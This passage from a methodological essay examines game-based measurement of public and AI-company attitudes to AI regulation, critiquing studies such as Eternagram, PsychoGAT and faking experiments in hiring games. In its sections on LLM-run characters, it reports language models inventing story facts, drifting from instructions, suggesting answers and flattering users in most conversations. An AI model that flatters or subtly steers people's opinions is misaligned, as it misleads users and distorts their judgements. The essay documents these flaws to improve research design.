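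These options should appeal equally to a player with no opinion on AI regulation, though players overall need not choose them equally often. The options above have similar lengths, and each gives a benefit and a drawback. None should earn more points or lead to a more exciting scene. A small pilot group could rate how kind, clever or exciting each option sounds, and the designer could rewrite any that stand out.

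Choosing the weaker bill should score zero on this question, the same as voting against the stronger bill. It may look like a halfway answer worth half a point, but the survey statement is about regulation that slows things down, and the weaker bill slows nothing. The designer should write down the scoring rule before anyone plays, because a researcher who has seen the results can find a rule that makes the game agree better with the survey.

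Even with careful writing, the vote doesn't mean quite the same thing as the survey answer.

| What the survey asks about | What the scene asks about | Who might answer differently |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation in general | One bill with a licence and a one-year wait | Someone who likes regulation but thinks licences favour big companies |
| The respondent's own government | An invented government | Someone who distrusts politicians at home but knows nothing bad about these |
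| AI as it is now | Larger systems that testers can't predict | Someone who thinks today's AI is harmless |
| Agreeing with a statement | Casting the deciding vote | Someone who supports regulation but doesn't want to keep a treatment from patients |
| Seven degrees of agreement | A vote that scores one or zero | Nobody, but mild and passionate supporters now look the same |

The designer can recover some of the lost detail by repeating the vote with bills that impose different delays, such as a month or five years. The longest delay a player accepts would then show how strongly she supports slowing down. Setting the game in the player's own country would bring back the real government, and with it her opinions of the party in power.

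Some survey questions may not convert into story choices. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asked people about 12 named AI risks and 10 scenarios, and matched the two sets in a table. Two of the named risks, misuse and AI risk in general, had no matching scenario because they were too broad for a single one. Extinction risk probably has the same problem. A scene in which an AI takes over a power grid would show how players react to that AI, which is a much narrower question.

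*PsychoGAT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated most of this procedure. One agent, running on the language model GPT-4, rewrites a psychological questionnaire as an interactive story, with two options for each item and a fixed score for each option. A second GPT-4 agent writes the scenes, and a third, the "critic", checks that the text doesn't hint at either option. An ordinary program adds up the scores, so the model telling the story can't change them afterwards.

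The story's personality scores correlated at 0.97 with an established scale. However, the players in that test were also GPT-4, which received a description of the trait and acted as someone who either had it or lacked it. Almost any test could tell two such groups apart. Yang and colleagues also tried the personality game on 12 people and report good results, but that is too few people to show that the method works. None of the questionnaires they converted measured an attitude to a public issue.

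### A game about a ruined planet

The closest model for a game about AI risk is *Eternagram*, which was designed to measure attitudes to climate change, another large and disputed danger. The player uses an imitation of Instagram to chat with Ryno, a stranger who has lost his memory. GPT-4 writes Ryno's messages, using text about a planet with a wrecked climate. When the player asks the right kind of question, such as where Ryno comes from, the story moves to its next level. Ryno turns out to be an AI archive that an alien civilisation built to monitor its planet.

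The researchers recruited players through the Chinese social network Red Book and surveyed them three weeks before the game, hoping they would forget the survey and not guess the game was about climate. Players rated 15 climate statements on a five-point scale and answered questions on personality and politics. They took the survey again after the game. Of the 68 people who responded to the recruitment, 33 completed everything.

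The game's measure was nine questions that Ryno asked at the end of the story, each with three answer options. The researchers had adapted them from the survey, but the survey was about Earth, where people argue over how bad climate change will be, while Ryno's planet had already been devastated. Four of the nine questions show the effect of the rewording.

| Survey statement | Ryno's version | What changed |
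|---|---|---|
| "I believe our climate is changing." | "It's hard to ignore how different our world has become, isn't it?" | It concerns Ryno's planet and invites a yes |
| "The actions of individuals can make a positive difference in global climate change." | "do you think we as individuals can still shift the tide?" | It asks about recovery after a disaster |
| "It is a waste of time to work to solve environmental problems." | "Do you ever feel like efforts to improve the situation are futile?" | Ryno has just praised collective effort |
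| "Knowing about environmental problems and issues is important to me." | "do you think it's important to stay informed about the issues affecting our world?" | Ryno adds that everyone should have the right to know |

The first of these is the most damaging. A player who thinks climate change on Earth is a hoax could still agree that Ryno's world has changed, because in the story it has, so the question tests whether the player was paying attention. A designer could easily make the same mistake in a game about AI by showing an AI escaping human control and then asking the player whether AI is dangerous.

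The researchers call the nine answers "in-game behavior", but they are opinions that Ryno asks the player for. Unlike the resident voting on the bill, the player never has to give something up to make a decision. This makes *Eternagram* closer to a gamified questionnaire than to a game-based assessment.

### Did the players move towards the game?

In-game scores correlated at 0.276 with a survey taken before the game (p = 0.120) and at 0.390 with the same survey taken afterwards (p = 0.025). The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if no true correlation existed, and researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as significant. The team concluded that in-game answers were unrelated to players' earlier attitudes but related to their later ones, and inferred an "assimilation effect", in which players' attitudes had moved towards the game.

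The numbers don't support this inference. With only 33 players, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.07 to 0.57 for the earlier survey and from about 0.05 to 0.65 for the later one. The intervals mostly overlap. Only one correlation passed the usual significance threshold, but that doesn't show that the two correlations differ.

A direct test of the difference also needs the correlation between the two surveys, because the same people filled in both. The *Eternagram* paper reports that this correlation was positive and significant but doesn't give its value, which with 33 people could be anything above about 0.34. If we assume it was 0.5, the usual test for two correlations that share a variable gives a z of about 0.67 and a p-value of about 0.5. This means that if in-game scores were equally related to both surveys, a gap at least this large would appear about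 half the time.

The result depends somewhat on that assumption, because the more stable people's answers are, the harder it is to attribute the gap to chance. If the two surveys correlated at 0.8, the p-value would be about 0.3. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a study of views on feminism, provides an extreme case. Its control group gave an opinion, recorded a short audio clip about it and then gave the opinion again, and the two answers correlated at 0.94. With that correlation, the p-value in the *Eternagram* test would be about 0.06, which still isn't significant. Climate answers given three weeks apart were almost certainly less stable than that.

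Even a clear difference between the correlations wouldn't show which way players' views had moved. A correlation depends on how people rank relative to each other. If every player became one point more worried about the climate, the average would rise but the correlation between the two surveys would stay the same. The most direct evidence of movement would be the average score before and after play, but the paper reports only correlations.

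The gap between 0.276 and 0.390 may well be due to chance. The team also calculated correlations with five personality traits and three political attitudes, bringing the total in the results to 29. If none of the relationships were real, one or two of the 29 would probably still be statistically significant.

If the gap is real, elapsed time could explain it even if the story had no effect. Players answered Ryno's questions and the second survey close together, probably in the same mood, and they may have wanted to be consistent. They had taken the first survey three weeks earlier. Two measures taken close together usually agree better than two taken weeks apart.

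The researchers say their altered questions may have caused the apparent shift. Players who had just answered nine questions about a ruined planet may have read the second survey with that planet in mind. Their understanding of the questions could have changed without any change in their attitudes to Earth's climate.

Dropout is a weaker explanation for the gap, since the same 33 people produced both correlations. It matters more when judging whom the results describe. The game was in English, which some participants didn't know well, and it sometimes crashed. Everyone who finished was between 18 and 34, and more than half were students. If people who found the climate story preachy were more likely to quit, the remaining players would be unusually receptive to it.

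The experiment was too small to rule out assimilation. Two comparison groups would have helped. One could have played an equally long game with Ryno about something other than the climate, to show how much survey answers differ after three weeks anyway. Another could have answered Ryno's nine questions after reading a short description of his planet, to show the effect of the new wording.

For measuring attitudes, it matters more whether the in-game answers reflected what players already thought. The earlier survey is the fairer test because the story couldn't have influenced it. Its correlation with the in-game answers was 0.276, so the two measures shared about 8% of their variation, and the true correlation could be zero. The researchers write that game behaviours provide "a meaningful metric for assessing attitudes", but 33 players are too few to show this.

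### What a talking character adds

Ryno, a character that runs on a language model, is the part of the game other designers are most likely to copy. Such a character lets players ask about whatever puzzles them and explain their views in their own words. In the voting scene, another panel member could answer questions about the bill. After the vote, she could ask why the player voted that way, and the answer would help distinguish someone who fears AI from someone who dislikes hospitals.

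Language models can already interview large numbers of people about public issues. For *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), a chatbot held 30-minute text interviews with 1,058 people in the US about the economic impact of AI. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated a model interviewer about as highly overall as an ordinary survey and found it more engaging in several ways. The interviews also brought out reasons that a long list of standard questions had missed.

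People may also be less guarded with a machine. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on a voice model that interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. Five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. Such openness would be valuable with AI company staff, although these students had no employer to worry about. Some students also gave shallower answers, and one explained, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper."

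Letting players type freely also has drawbacks. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 130 people to two versions of a game about organising a campus festival. In one, players typed freely to characters run by a language model, and in the other, they picked from prepared lines and got scripted replies. The language-model version took more mental effort in all seven parts of the game. Its players felt more in control, but they trusted the system less, found it harder to use and didn't enjoy the game more overall.

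Hsu and colleagues changed two things at once, so some of the extra effort probably came from typing rather than the model. Either way, tired players can distort the results. A player who has spent 20 minutes composing messages may pick whichever option takes the least thought, as one player of the conscientiousness game did. Others may quit. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that conversational interviews get more specific answers but are more burdensome and have more dropouts.

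### When every player meets a different character

In the game, a language model writes new replies for each player, so two people who vote differently on the bill may have heard different things about it. In a paper survey, everyone reads the same question.

*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) measured how far such conversations stray from the designer's story. In the study's game, 33 players questioned a suspect in a kidnapping. In one version, a single language model played the suspect, using detailed instructions that included the story. Nothing checked its replies, and 17.8% of them contained a serious error, such as an invented alibi or witness. Ten players got a confession within the 20-minute session, some by bluffing about evidence or pretending to be the suspect's lawyer. These ten missed much of the story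 that should have come first.

At that rate, a player who got ten replies about the bill would see nearly two serious errors on average. One error might be an accident at an AI laboratory that wasn't in the designer's story. The player's vote would then be partly a response to that accident, but a researcher who looked only at the votes would mistake it for a general attitude to regulation.

Rahmati and Zhao also built a stricter version that kept the facts of the case in a fixed tree. One model chose which fact the suspect could reveal next, another wrote the reply, and a third checked it. Serious errors fell to 6.3% of replies, and nobody got a confession early. But players more often felt that information came "out of nowhere", because the system sometimes forced a fact into the conversation where it didn't belong. In a measurement game, giving players more nearly the same information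 is worth making the character slightly stilted.

Characters can also drift from their instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which this happened within as few as eight rounds of conversation. A character that starts neutral about the bill might be taking sides by the time of the vote. *Eternagram* was exposed to this risk because all its attitude questions came at the end.

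### Leading and flattering

Telling a character to be neutral does not guarantee that it will be. The model that Zhang and colleagues tested as an interviewer sometimes suggested answers. After a student described how companies might train new employees with AI, it replied that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes", which the student hadn't said. It was also told to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns that contained a question contained at least two, and students often answered only the first.

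A model's own leanings can affect people's opinions even when nobody asks it to persuade them. Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned 616 people in the UK either to talk to GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes or to record their views alone. Participants rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). One group of chat participants, whose model had no instructions to take a side, moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" compared with people who only recorded their views.

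That shift is small, but a game about AI risk might be used to look for differences of a similar size. A designer can't assume that a model's output on AI regulation is balanced, especially since the company that made the model would be regulated. Any bias could also change whenever the designer switches to a newer model.

The other worry is flattery, which Frantzi and colleagues found in 98% of conversations with the model that had no assigned side and in about 87% of the others. Flattery made people feel the model agreed with them, but it was unrelated to how much their opinions changed. However, few conversations were free of flattery, so the study had little to compare the flattering ones with.

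*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives more reason for concern because its two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, randomly assigned people to a flattering model or a more critical one. Flattery changed how people judged their own behaviour in a personal conflict and made them less inclined to repair the relationship. A player may also want to feel good about how she voted in a game. If the character calls her first vote wise, she has a reason to vote the same way again, and her later votes will make her attitude look firmer than it is.

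Designers can tell the character not to praise players, but players may like it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47. They exchanged about the same number of messages with each, so making a character less flattering may not shorten conversations.

Several of these experiments used older models, including GPT-4o, and the exact error rates will differ with current ones. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on such characters and found no shared benchmark for how believable or coherent their dialogue is. A designer therefore has to test each character in the game where it will be used.

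### Keeping the character away from the score

The most useful precaution is to write the attitude questions by hand and give every player the same ones, as *Eternagram* did after its designers considered letting the model generate them. In the voting scene, the designer would write the facts about the bill, the three options and the scoring rule. The language model would handle only the conversation around them, using a fixed list of facts. Giving the model fresh instructions before each vote and keeping conversations shorter than eight rounds should reduce drift.

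If the model has to word some questions itself, the designer needs to check how much they vary. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model wrote new questions for each participant on ten fixed topics, and the researchers measured how similar their wording was. Questions on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.34 for questions on different topics. This shows that the model kept to its topics, but similarity scores are little help in detecting bias. "Should the government slow down AI?" and "Surely the government should slow down AI?" would score as very similar, even though the second encourages people to answer yes.

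People are better at spotting that kind of push. Two readers who don't know how a player voted could mark every reply in the transcript that favours one side. But if players who voted for the bill heard more arguments for it, the arguments may have persuaded them, or the players may have asked for those arguments because they already supported the bill.

An experiment can separate these explanations. The designer could randomly assign some players a character who argues for the bill, some a character who argues against it, and the rest a scripted character who only states the facts. If 60% vote for the bill after hearing the first character and 40% after hearing the second, switching the character's side moves the result by 20 points. The designer would then know how much an accidental bias could distort the result, and whether it is safer to use the script for everyone.

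## Checking whether players can still give the answers that look good

A player with the deciding vote on an AI bill can still vote the way she thinks will look best. Psychologists call this faking, which *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) defines as deliberately presenting oneself in an overly favourable light. A player who works for an AI company may wonder who will see the result, however evenly the designer has balanced the options. Self-deception is a separate problem, and a game might fail to detect it even if nobody could fake their answers.

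Most experiments on faking in games come from research on hiring, where applicants have a reason to look good. These experiments usually compare how much scores change in a game and in a questionnaire when people try to make a good impression.

### How a game could get in the way

To fake their answers, a player has to realise what the game measures, work out which choice looks best and keep making that choice as the story goes on. A game can make each of these steps harder, but mostly while the player hasn't guessed its purpose.

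The designer can hide a game's purpose among other activities. *Construct validity of a personality assessment game in a simulated selection situation* (Barends and de Vries, 2022) tested a game called *Building Docks*. The player develops a harbour alongside three computer-controlled neighbours, splits money with them, deals with problems at work and picks things such as a car. All of this counts towards a score for honesty–humility, the personality trait of being sincere, fair and uninterested in luxury.

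Few players would suspect that their choice of car affects a score for honesty, but a player who does can pick a modest car as easily as she can tick a modest answer. *Gamified personality assessment* (2019) tested virtual choices of this kind by telling people to fake their responses, and found the choices just as easy to fake as answers to a questionnaire.

A game can also keep players too busy to fake their answers. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Gamified Assessment Tool for Antisocial Personality Traits* that following a branching story uses up the mental effort that faking needs, and that players start trying to survive in the story instead of impressing an assessor. This may work on players who have to judge each scene afresh, but a player who has guessed the game's purpose can follow a simple rule, such as "always pick the safer option", which takes almost no effort and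 works in every branch.

The remaining defence is to offer no obviously right option. *A Serious Game for Soft Skills Assessment in Human Resources* (Boutrouille, Fichet and Dinet, 2026) describes a game that lacked this defence in one part, where players chose lines of dialogue meant to reveal how they work in a team. Among the 35 people with complete data, the scores were almost unrelated to those from a questionnaire on the same qualities (correlations from -0.07 to 0.13), apparently because most players chose the cooperative replies. Boutrouille and Fichet work for the company that makes the game, so they had no commercial reason to report this failure.

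Balanced options avoid that problem when the player asks herself which one is better, but they are less useful when she asks which one her employer would prefer. A vote for a licence and a vote against it may look equally respectable to a stranger, but not to someone whose company is campaigning against licences.

### When researchers tell people to fake

The simplest test is to ask people to fake and see whether they can. *Game-Like Personality Measures Reduce Faking and Careless Responding* (Harman, 2022) used a text adventure in which the player wakes in a cave and has to find a way to the surface. The player's thirty choices measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, a player who hears a stranger shouting in the tunnels and runs to help scores high on openness.

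Seventy-five students played the game and filled in a 50-item questionnaire. One to four weeks later they did both again, this time trying to look like the best candidate for a job. Their questionnaire scores improved on all five traits, and their game scores improved on all but conscientiousness. The improvement was smaller in the game than on the questionnaire for three traits, and about the same for extraversion and agreeableness.

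So the game made faking harder but didn't prevent it. The comparison may also have slightly favoured the game, because the students received their questionnaire scores with an explanation after the first session, which taught them something about how to fake the questionnaire.

Landers and Collmus (2022) got a more mixed result in *Gamifying a Personality Measure by Converting It into a Story*. They rewrote a conscientiousness questionnaire and an openness questionnaire as stories, and gave 426 people both the original and the story versions. The story format made conscientiousness harder to fake, but not openness. Only the conscientiousness result supports Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues, who cite this study as evidence that gamified tests resist faking.

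The stories also predicted people's performance less well than the original questionnaires did, so an employer who switched to them would have had a worse test overall, despite somewhat more protection against faking on one trait.

### When people have a reason to fake

People who can fake a test won't necessarily do so. Tang and colleagues tried to give players a reason to fake by offering money. In their game, the player is an employee who has just finished a one-month probation and wants a permanent job. She deals with a leak, an audit and quarrelling colleagues, and is dismissed whatever she does. A neural network turns her choices into a score for antisocial traits such as callousness and deceitfulness.

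In the trial, 148 people played the game and completed a questionnaire. Half were told their payment would rise from 9 to 15 yuan (about $1.25 to $2.10) if their results showed that they were "rational".

| Average antisocial score | No bonus | Bonus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 2.201 | 2.066 | 0.02 |
| Game | 2.185 | 2.156 | 0.71 |

People who could earn the bonus described themselves as less antisocial in the questionnaire than the other group did, but the two groups' game scores hardly differed. Tang and colleagues conclude that the game is hard to manipulate.

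The table doesn't quite show that, because the trial could have missed a change in the game scores. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 0.16 to a rise of about 0.10, so the game scores could have fallen as much as the questionnaire scores did.

As with *Eternagram*, the claim needs a direct test of the difference, which Tang and colleagues don't report. A rough test is possible, but its result depends on how strongly game and questionnaire scores correlated within the trial. The p-value for the difference is about 0.01 if the correlation was 0.8, as it was in the earlier sample used to build the scoring model, and about 0.11 if it was only 0.5.

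The effect of the bonus is harder to interpret because players who wanted it may have moved in opposite directions and left the average unchanged. In a questionnaire, a "rational" person presumably isn't hostile or impulsive, but in a game about keeping a job, blaming a colleague might look just as rational as admitting fault. The researchers also used lie-detection questions to discard 52 of the original 200 responses, which may have removed some of the players most eager to fake their answers. One of the team's affiliations is a company that sells talent assessments.

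Barends and de Vries used an imaginary job instead of money. In two experiments, people who played *Building Docks* in a simulated job selection got about the same honesty–humility scores as a control group. Game scores also matched questionnaire scores about equally well in both groups. The evidence was mixed on whether the game's validity depended on how good players were at working out what a test measures. LTP, a firm of business psychologists, funded the work.

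These results are compatible with the earlier finding that people can fake virtual choices when told to, because players may be able to fake a game but not think of it, or not care enough to try. In *Valence, instrumentality, expectancy, and ability*, 201 people took a personality test as part of applying for a task, after reading that the job required perfectionism. The strongest predictor of how much they faked was how much they wanted the job. An imaginary job or an extra six yuan is a weaker reason to fake than a career, so these experiments probably apply more to the public than to AI company staff.

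### Adding pictures, sound and a story

Making a test look more like a game doesn't seem to be enough to stop players from giving the answers that look good. In *Gamifying a situational judgment test with immersion and control game elements*, Landers, Auer and Abraham (2020) used a test that asks how the respondent would handle nine customer-service situations. They randomly assigned people to get the situations as text, audio, still pictures with audio, or animated video. Half of the versions also let people choose the order of the scenes and replay any recordings.

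Scores were about the same in every version, and so was their relationship with cognitive ability. The experiment wasn't designed to test faking, because everyone had the same incentive, a $20 bonus for the top ten scorers. If video had made people more candid, though, their scores should have been lower, and there was no sign of that. The 240 people in the analysis were spread over eight versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The company that owns the test paid the participants and employed one of the researchers.

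Players scored higher on conscientiousness in the space-base game by Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues than on the questionnaire, though scores on such a flattering trait should fall if play makes people franker. Having to prove themselves human may have encouraged players to make a good impression. The order of the tests could also explain the rise, since everyone took the questionnaire first. For each trait, scores in the game and the questionnaire correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, so two versions can rank people similarly even when one makes everybody look better.

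### Is disagreement with a questionnaire a good sign?

Scores from games that don't reuse a questionnaire's items usually correlate with it much less than scores from games that do. *Building Docks* scores correlated with self-reported honesty–humility at 0.33 among 116 recent Dutch graduates and 0.28 among 287 American online workers. A critic could say the game barely measures the trait.

Montefiori and Panagiotidi argue in *Does coefficient size really matter?* that low correlations like these can be a good sign for a game. If people flatter themselves in questionnaires but not in games, the two sets of scores can't agree closely. Two questionnaires may agree partly because people flatter themselves in both. Montefiori worked at Arctic Shores, which sells game-based assessments and would benefit if customers stopped worrying about low correlations.

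Faking affects how well personality questionnaires predict outcomes. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, by Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, compared 80 pairs of samples. In each pair, one sample answered honestly and the other had a reason to fake or was told to. Even for the least affected trait, the correlation between questionnaire scores and outcomes differed by an average of 0.05.

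Montefiori and Panagiotidi also look for the right kind of evidence by comparing groups that differ in how strongly they tend to give answers that make them look good. If they are right, games and questionnaires should agree better among people who tend to do this less.

But a low correlation can have causes other than people giving answers that look good. *Swipe right on personality*, which compared a swipe-based phone test with an ordinary questionnaire, lists social desirability as a likely cause alongside differences in rating scales, devices and connection speeds. A badly made game would also correlate poorly with a questionnaire, and its maker could still blame answers meant to look good.

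The effect of random noise can be calculated. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise, from 0 to 1. The standard formula for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by noise, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the game)

Suppose a questionnaire on AI risk has a reliability of 0.81, and a researcher tries two games. One game precisely measures a franker opinion, which is only partly related to what people say in the questionnaire. The other measures exactly what the questionnaire does, including people's tendency to give answers that look good, but with a lot of random error.

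| | Precise game | Noisy game |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| True correlation with the questionnaire | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Observed correlation** | **0.36** | **0.36** |
| True shift when people fake | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Observed shift when people fake** | **0.20** | **0.20** |

The observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.36 for the precise game and 1.00 × √(0.81 × 0.16) = 0.36 for the noisy one. The researcher therefore can't tell from the observed correlations which game gets franker answers.

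A faking experiment may not show whether a game is harder to fake or just noisier. The last two rows give shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Noise spreads scores out, so the same amount of faking looks smaller in these units. The observed shift is the true shift multiplied by the square root of the reliability. On the questionnaire, for example, a true shift of 0.50 would show up as 0.45. Both games appear to cut faking by more than half, even though people fake the noisy one just as much as the questionnaire.

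Resistance to faking means little without evidence that the game measures the trait, because a game that picked scores at random would also be impossible to fake. In the master's thesis *Gamification of Individual Differences*, Fiore found no support for the idea that gamified tests can measure differences between people.

Researchers can tell the two games apart by estimating reliability, for instance by having people play again a few weeks later. This takes more than a handful of players. Tang and colleagues retested ten people and got a reliability of 0.78, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.10 to 0.94, which includes the reliabilities of both games in the example. Games aren't always noisier than questionnaires. In another experiment by Harman, 186 of 204 students passed all the attention checks in the game, compared with 158 in the questionnaire.

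Noise explains little of the low correlation for *Building Docks*. In the American sample, the game had an estimated reliability of 0.73 and the questionnaire 0.94. Correcting for noise by applying the formula in reverse raises the correlation only from 0.28 to about 0.34. The game must therefore have measured something that the questionnaire mostly didn't, which could be a franker kind of honesty or something unrelated to honesty.

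One way to find out is to compare how well the game and the questionnaire predict behaviour. In a later session, 241 of the American players tossed a coin twice and earned 50 cents if they reported two heads. About 25% would be expected to get two heads, but 66% reported them. Players with higher honesty–humility scores in the game claimed the money less often (a correlation of -0.19). Adding the game scores to a prediction based on the questionnaire, age and gender improved it slightly. A measure of the variation explained, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08 to 0.11.

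Adding the game to the questionnaire did not improve predictions of unethical business decisions or bad behaviour at work. Montefiori and Panagiotidi could reply that the questionnaire had an unfair advantage, because people reported both outcomes themselves. But the game had an advantage in predicting the coin-toss result, because tossing coins for money resembles the scenes in which players split money, and those scenes predicted that result best. A fair comparison would need an outcome that resembles neither format, such as an employer's records of theft.

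### What changes when the subject is AI risk

Researchers studying attitudes to AI risk can't check answers against a known result, as they could with a coin toss. They also can't assume that everyone who fakes will fake in the same direction. Nearly all job applicants want to look honest and hard-working, but at an AI company some staff may want to look loyal and others worried. If equal numbers do each, the average won't move, and the game will seem immune to faking even if half the players are doing it.

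Staff will also recognise the subject immediately. An engineer choosing between releasing a model and testing it for longer knows what the choice is about, whereas a student in a cave doesn't know that running towards a stranger counts as openness. *Liar liar when stakes are higher* (2020) suggests that this recognition matters. In a simulated job selection with 252 people, participants exaggerated their knowledge more on topics relevant to the job than on irrelevant ones. Hiding an opinion is different from exaggerating knowledge, but in both cases people have most reason to distort the answers they think count.

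The designer could disguise the subject by replacing the AI model with, say, a new dam that engineers want to inspect for longer. Staff would be less likely to guess the game's purpose, but the better the disguise, the less their choices would reflect their views on AI risk. The dam game would measure attitudes to dams, and a person may be much more or much less worried about AI than about dams.

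A weaker disguise keeps the game set at an AI company but mixes the safety decisions with others about hiring, prices and office space. That might stop members of the public from noticing which decisions are being measured, but a nervous employee will probably assume that every safety decision is, and she can treat the rest as filler.

Even a well-disguised game may not stay disguised, because one player who works out its purpose can tell a whole team. Players can also use AI to choose their answers. Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment* discusses generative AI as a new aid to faking personality tests, and AI lab staff could easily paste a scene into a chatbot and ask which option would look best to their employer. Timing each choice might expose some of this, but players may also be slow because they are thinking.

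The safest assumption is therefore that staff know what the game is about, so it should be tested on people who also know. The researcher could tell everyone the purpose and randomly divide them into three groups. One would play normally, one would try to please an employer who opposes regulation, and one would try to please an employer who worries about catastrophe. Everyone would also answer a plain questionnaire under the same instructions. Keeping the two faking groups separate prevents their opposite shifts from cancelling out, and comparing each with the normal group shows whether the game is easier to fake in one direction.

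The number of people such a test needs depends on how hard they try to fake their answers. Suppose faking shifts game scores half as much as questionnaire scores, and the two scores correlate at 0.5. If faking shifts questionnaire scores by a full standard deviation, as clear instructions might, about 65 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two shifts. If it shifts them by only a third of a standard deviation, as Tang and colleagues' bonus did, the test would need more than 500 people per group.

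AI companies are unlikely to supply that many volunteers for a trial run. Software engineers at other companies could take their place, since they would understand the scenes and could follow instructions to give the answers that look good. Testing them would show whether informed players can fake their answers, but not how many AI company staff would do so.

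## Separating a player's opinion from the wish to win

A player with nobody to impress may still set her opinion aside because she wants to win. Suppose a game about an AI company awards ten points for every model it releases on time. A player who thinks the company should test for longer has to decide whether to give up ten points to act on that view, when testing in the game protects no real people. If 60% of players would rather delay but only 20% care enough to give up the points, the game will record 20% support for delay, which is 40 percentage points too low because of the scoring incentive.

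Rewarding caution causes the opposite error. If early releases usually end in a disaster that loses the game, players will learn to delay, and the public will look more worried than it is.

### How games distort choices

Gundry and Deterding trace the validity problems of research games to four sources.

| Source | What goes wrong | In a game about releasing AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Changing one rule changes other things too | Adding a rival increases the pressure but also makes the game harder |
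| Variance | Players meet different events, so they don't all take the same test | One player reaches round four rich and another nearly bankrupt |
| Framing | People follow the norms of play instead of those of the real situation | Bluffing and ruthlessness become good play |
| Players | Volunteers for games differ from other people, and experience helps | Strategy players quickly find out that early releases win |

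Even careful researchers can miss a confound in a complex game. In one experiment on video-game violence, some people played a racing game that rewarded them for killing pedestrians and opponents, while others played a version that prevented it. The violent version also gave players a second thing to compete over, so competition could explain a difference that seemed to come from violence.

The catalogue is partly educated guesses, because Gundry and Deterding's literature search found only ten relevant papers. They filled the gaps by asking how each standard threat to validity might arise in a game.

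Framing matters most for the incentive effect. Actions in a game have milder consequences, so people may take risks that they would avoid at work. A game also allows them to be ruthless. Other players may call someone a spoilsport for not trying to win, whereas an employee who tried to win a real safety meeting would alarm her colleagues.

Gundry and Deterding give the example of a game meant to find out which ice cream people like. If answering "chocolate" earns an advantage, people who prefer strawberry will answer "chocolate". They have played well within the rules, but the data don't reflect their preferences. A game about AI that rewards speed has the same fault, which is harder to notice because few designers firmly expect a particular number of players to favour delay.

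Even in a game without points, some options are more fun to choose than others. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, write that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. An option like "Wait six months" is at a disadvantage in any game, because people who play want something to happen.

### Making honesty the best move

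A designer could try to make use of the player's wish to win. *Intrinsic Elicitation* (Gundry and Deterding, 2018) proposes three rules for doing so. Making a move should require players to give the researcher the information she wants. Those moves should be the main part of the game. An honest answer should be rewarded at least as well as any other and take no more effort.

A game can measure an ability by rewarding it. In the long jump, the only way to win is to jump as far as possible, which is what the judges want to measure. But a game can't reward players for giving their true opinions, because the designer can't check what those opinions are. The best a designer can do is give every answer the same reward and make each take the same effort, so that a player gains nothing by giving a false one.

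A game that rewarded players for agreeing with each other about AI risk would measure what they think is popular. Gundry (2022), in *Designing Games to Collect Human-Subject Data*, describes this problem in *Apetopia*, a game that collects judgements about colour. The player runs through a city and picks whichever of two coloured gates looks closer to the colour of the sky. When earlier players have mostly agreed on a gate, the player gets a boost for choosing it and loses health and distance for choosing the other. Once Gundry worked this out, the choice became a guess about what other people had picked.

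Equal rewards don't guarantee good answers either. Gundry and Deterding (2022) tested this in *Trading accuracy for enjoyment?* with a puzzle built on their own rules. Players cleared coloured shapes from a grid by choosing three words that described them, such as "big", "red" and "circle". Word order didn't affect the score, and the game shuffled the buttons so that no order was consistently easier to enter. English speakers have strong intuitions about word order and say "big red circle", not "red big circle", so the researchers could check a subjective judgement against a known answer.

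A comparison group used the same kind of buttons to describe one highlighted shape at a time, with no score or levels. In the first experiment, with 96 people, 45% of the phrases in the game had the normal English order, compared with 67% in the plain task. Random clicking would have produced about 17%. In the second experiment, with 136 people, 32% of the phrases in the game matched what the same person later judged to be grammatical, compared with 43% in the plain task. People enjoyed the game more in both experiments, by about 0.6 and 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

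Part of the first gap may have come from the instructions, because only the comparison group was told to use the word order that felt most correct. Without that instruction in the second experiment, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Gundry suggests that players busy planning which shapes to clear had less attention left for word order.

Carelessness of this kind would pull an opinion measure towards an even split. Suppose 80% of players favour delaying a release, but 30% of choices are careless and split evenly between the two options. The game will then show 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% in favour of delay. A researcher could easily mistake the lower figure for a sign that people are franker in games and less worried than they claim.

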